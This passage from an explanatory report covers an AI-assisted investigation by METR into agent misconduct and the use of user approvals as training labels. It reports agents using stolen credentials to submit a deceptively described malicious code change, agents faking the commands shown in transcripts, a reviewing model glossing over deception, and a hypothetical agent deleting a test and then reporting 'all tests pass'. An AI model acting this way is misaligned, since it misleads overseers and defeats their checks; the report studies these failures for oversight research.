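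OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators ran it as a team of agents that searched the record for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for the investigators to check. Short passages often made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model's reports were hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

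The investigators did catch some serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

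GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents involved, which gave it a conflict of interest in its analysis. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. A different company's model would have had less of a conflict, though it could have made other mistakes.

The record was not fully trustworthy either. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The model searched for this and found it in 96 transcripts, about 7%, but the investigators knew it had missed some cases. All the examples they found were obvious small tests. They couldn't rule out that there were subtler ones, or that agents had altered messages on the board.

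The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note.

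The investigation still produced a detailed account of events, which METR says would have been infeasible in six days without AI help. The most trustworthy findings are those a person could check against the original record, such as who sent a particular message. General impressions of the agents' motives depend more on which material the model selected.

### Approvals and interruptions as training labels

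Users supervising an agent live approve or refuse many actions, and a developer could train the agent on these decisions by rewarding approved actions and penalizing refused ones. But a user who approves a command has only agreed to let it run. She may have no opinion on whether it was a good step, and she often decides in a second or two, in the middle of other work.

Such labels can look better than they are, as with the hurried reviewer in the earlier example. Of her 970 approvals, 966 went to harmless requests, so they are 99.6% accurate if approval means "harmless". But training on her decisions would reward four of the five harmful actions, and 29 of her 30 refusals would penalise harmless ones. The developer could use planted requests to estimate how many harmful actions she approves, but not to identify which ones.

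Training could also make approval requests less informative. Suppose an agent deleted a test to get its voucher fix through and now asks for permission to push the change. "Checkout crash fixed, all tests pass" will probably win approval faster than a message that mentions the deletion. If approvals count as rewards, the agent learns to write the first kind of message. Mitchell and her co-authors warn of this loop, in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and training then produces more of them. They present it as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed agent, but it closely resembles what happened when developers trained chat models on users' approval.

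Interruptions are a mixed signal too. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step herself or had changed what she wanted. Penalizing every interruption would punish the agent for this last group as well.

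Blanket approval also biases the labels toward newer users, because a session with the checks off yields no individual decisions. If a developer counted every action in such a session as approved, the agent would be rewarded for actions that no one had seen.

Some of these decisions are worth keeping. A refusal with a written reason is a critique, and an interruption followed by "you're editing the wrong file" identifies a mistake close to where it happened. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent. A reviewer could judge a sample of the approvals again later, with more time and knowing what each action did, and the developer could train on the second judgment.
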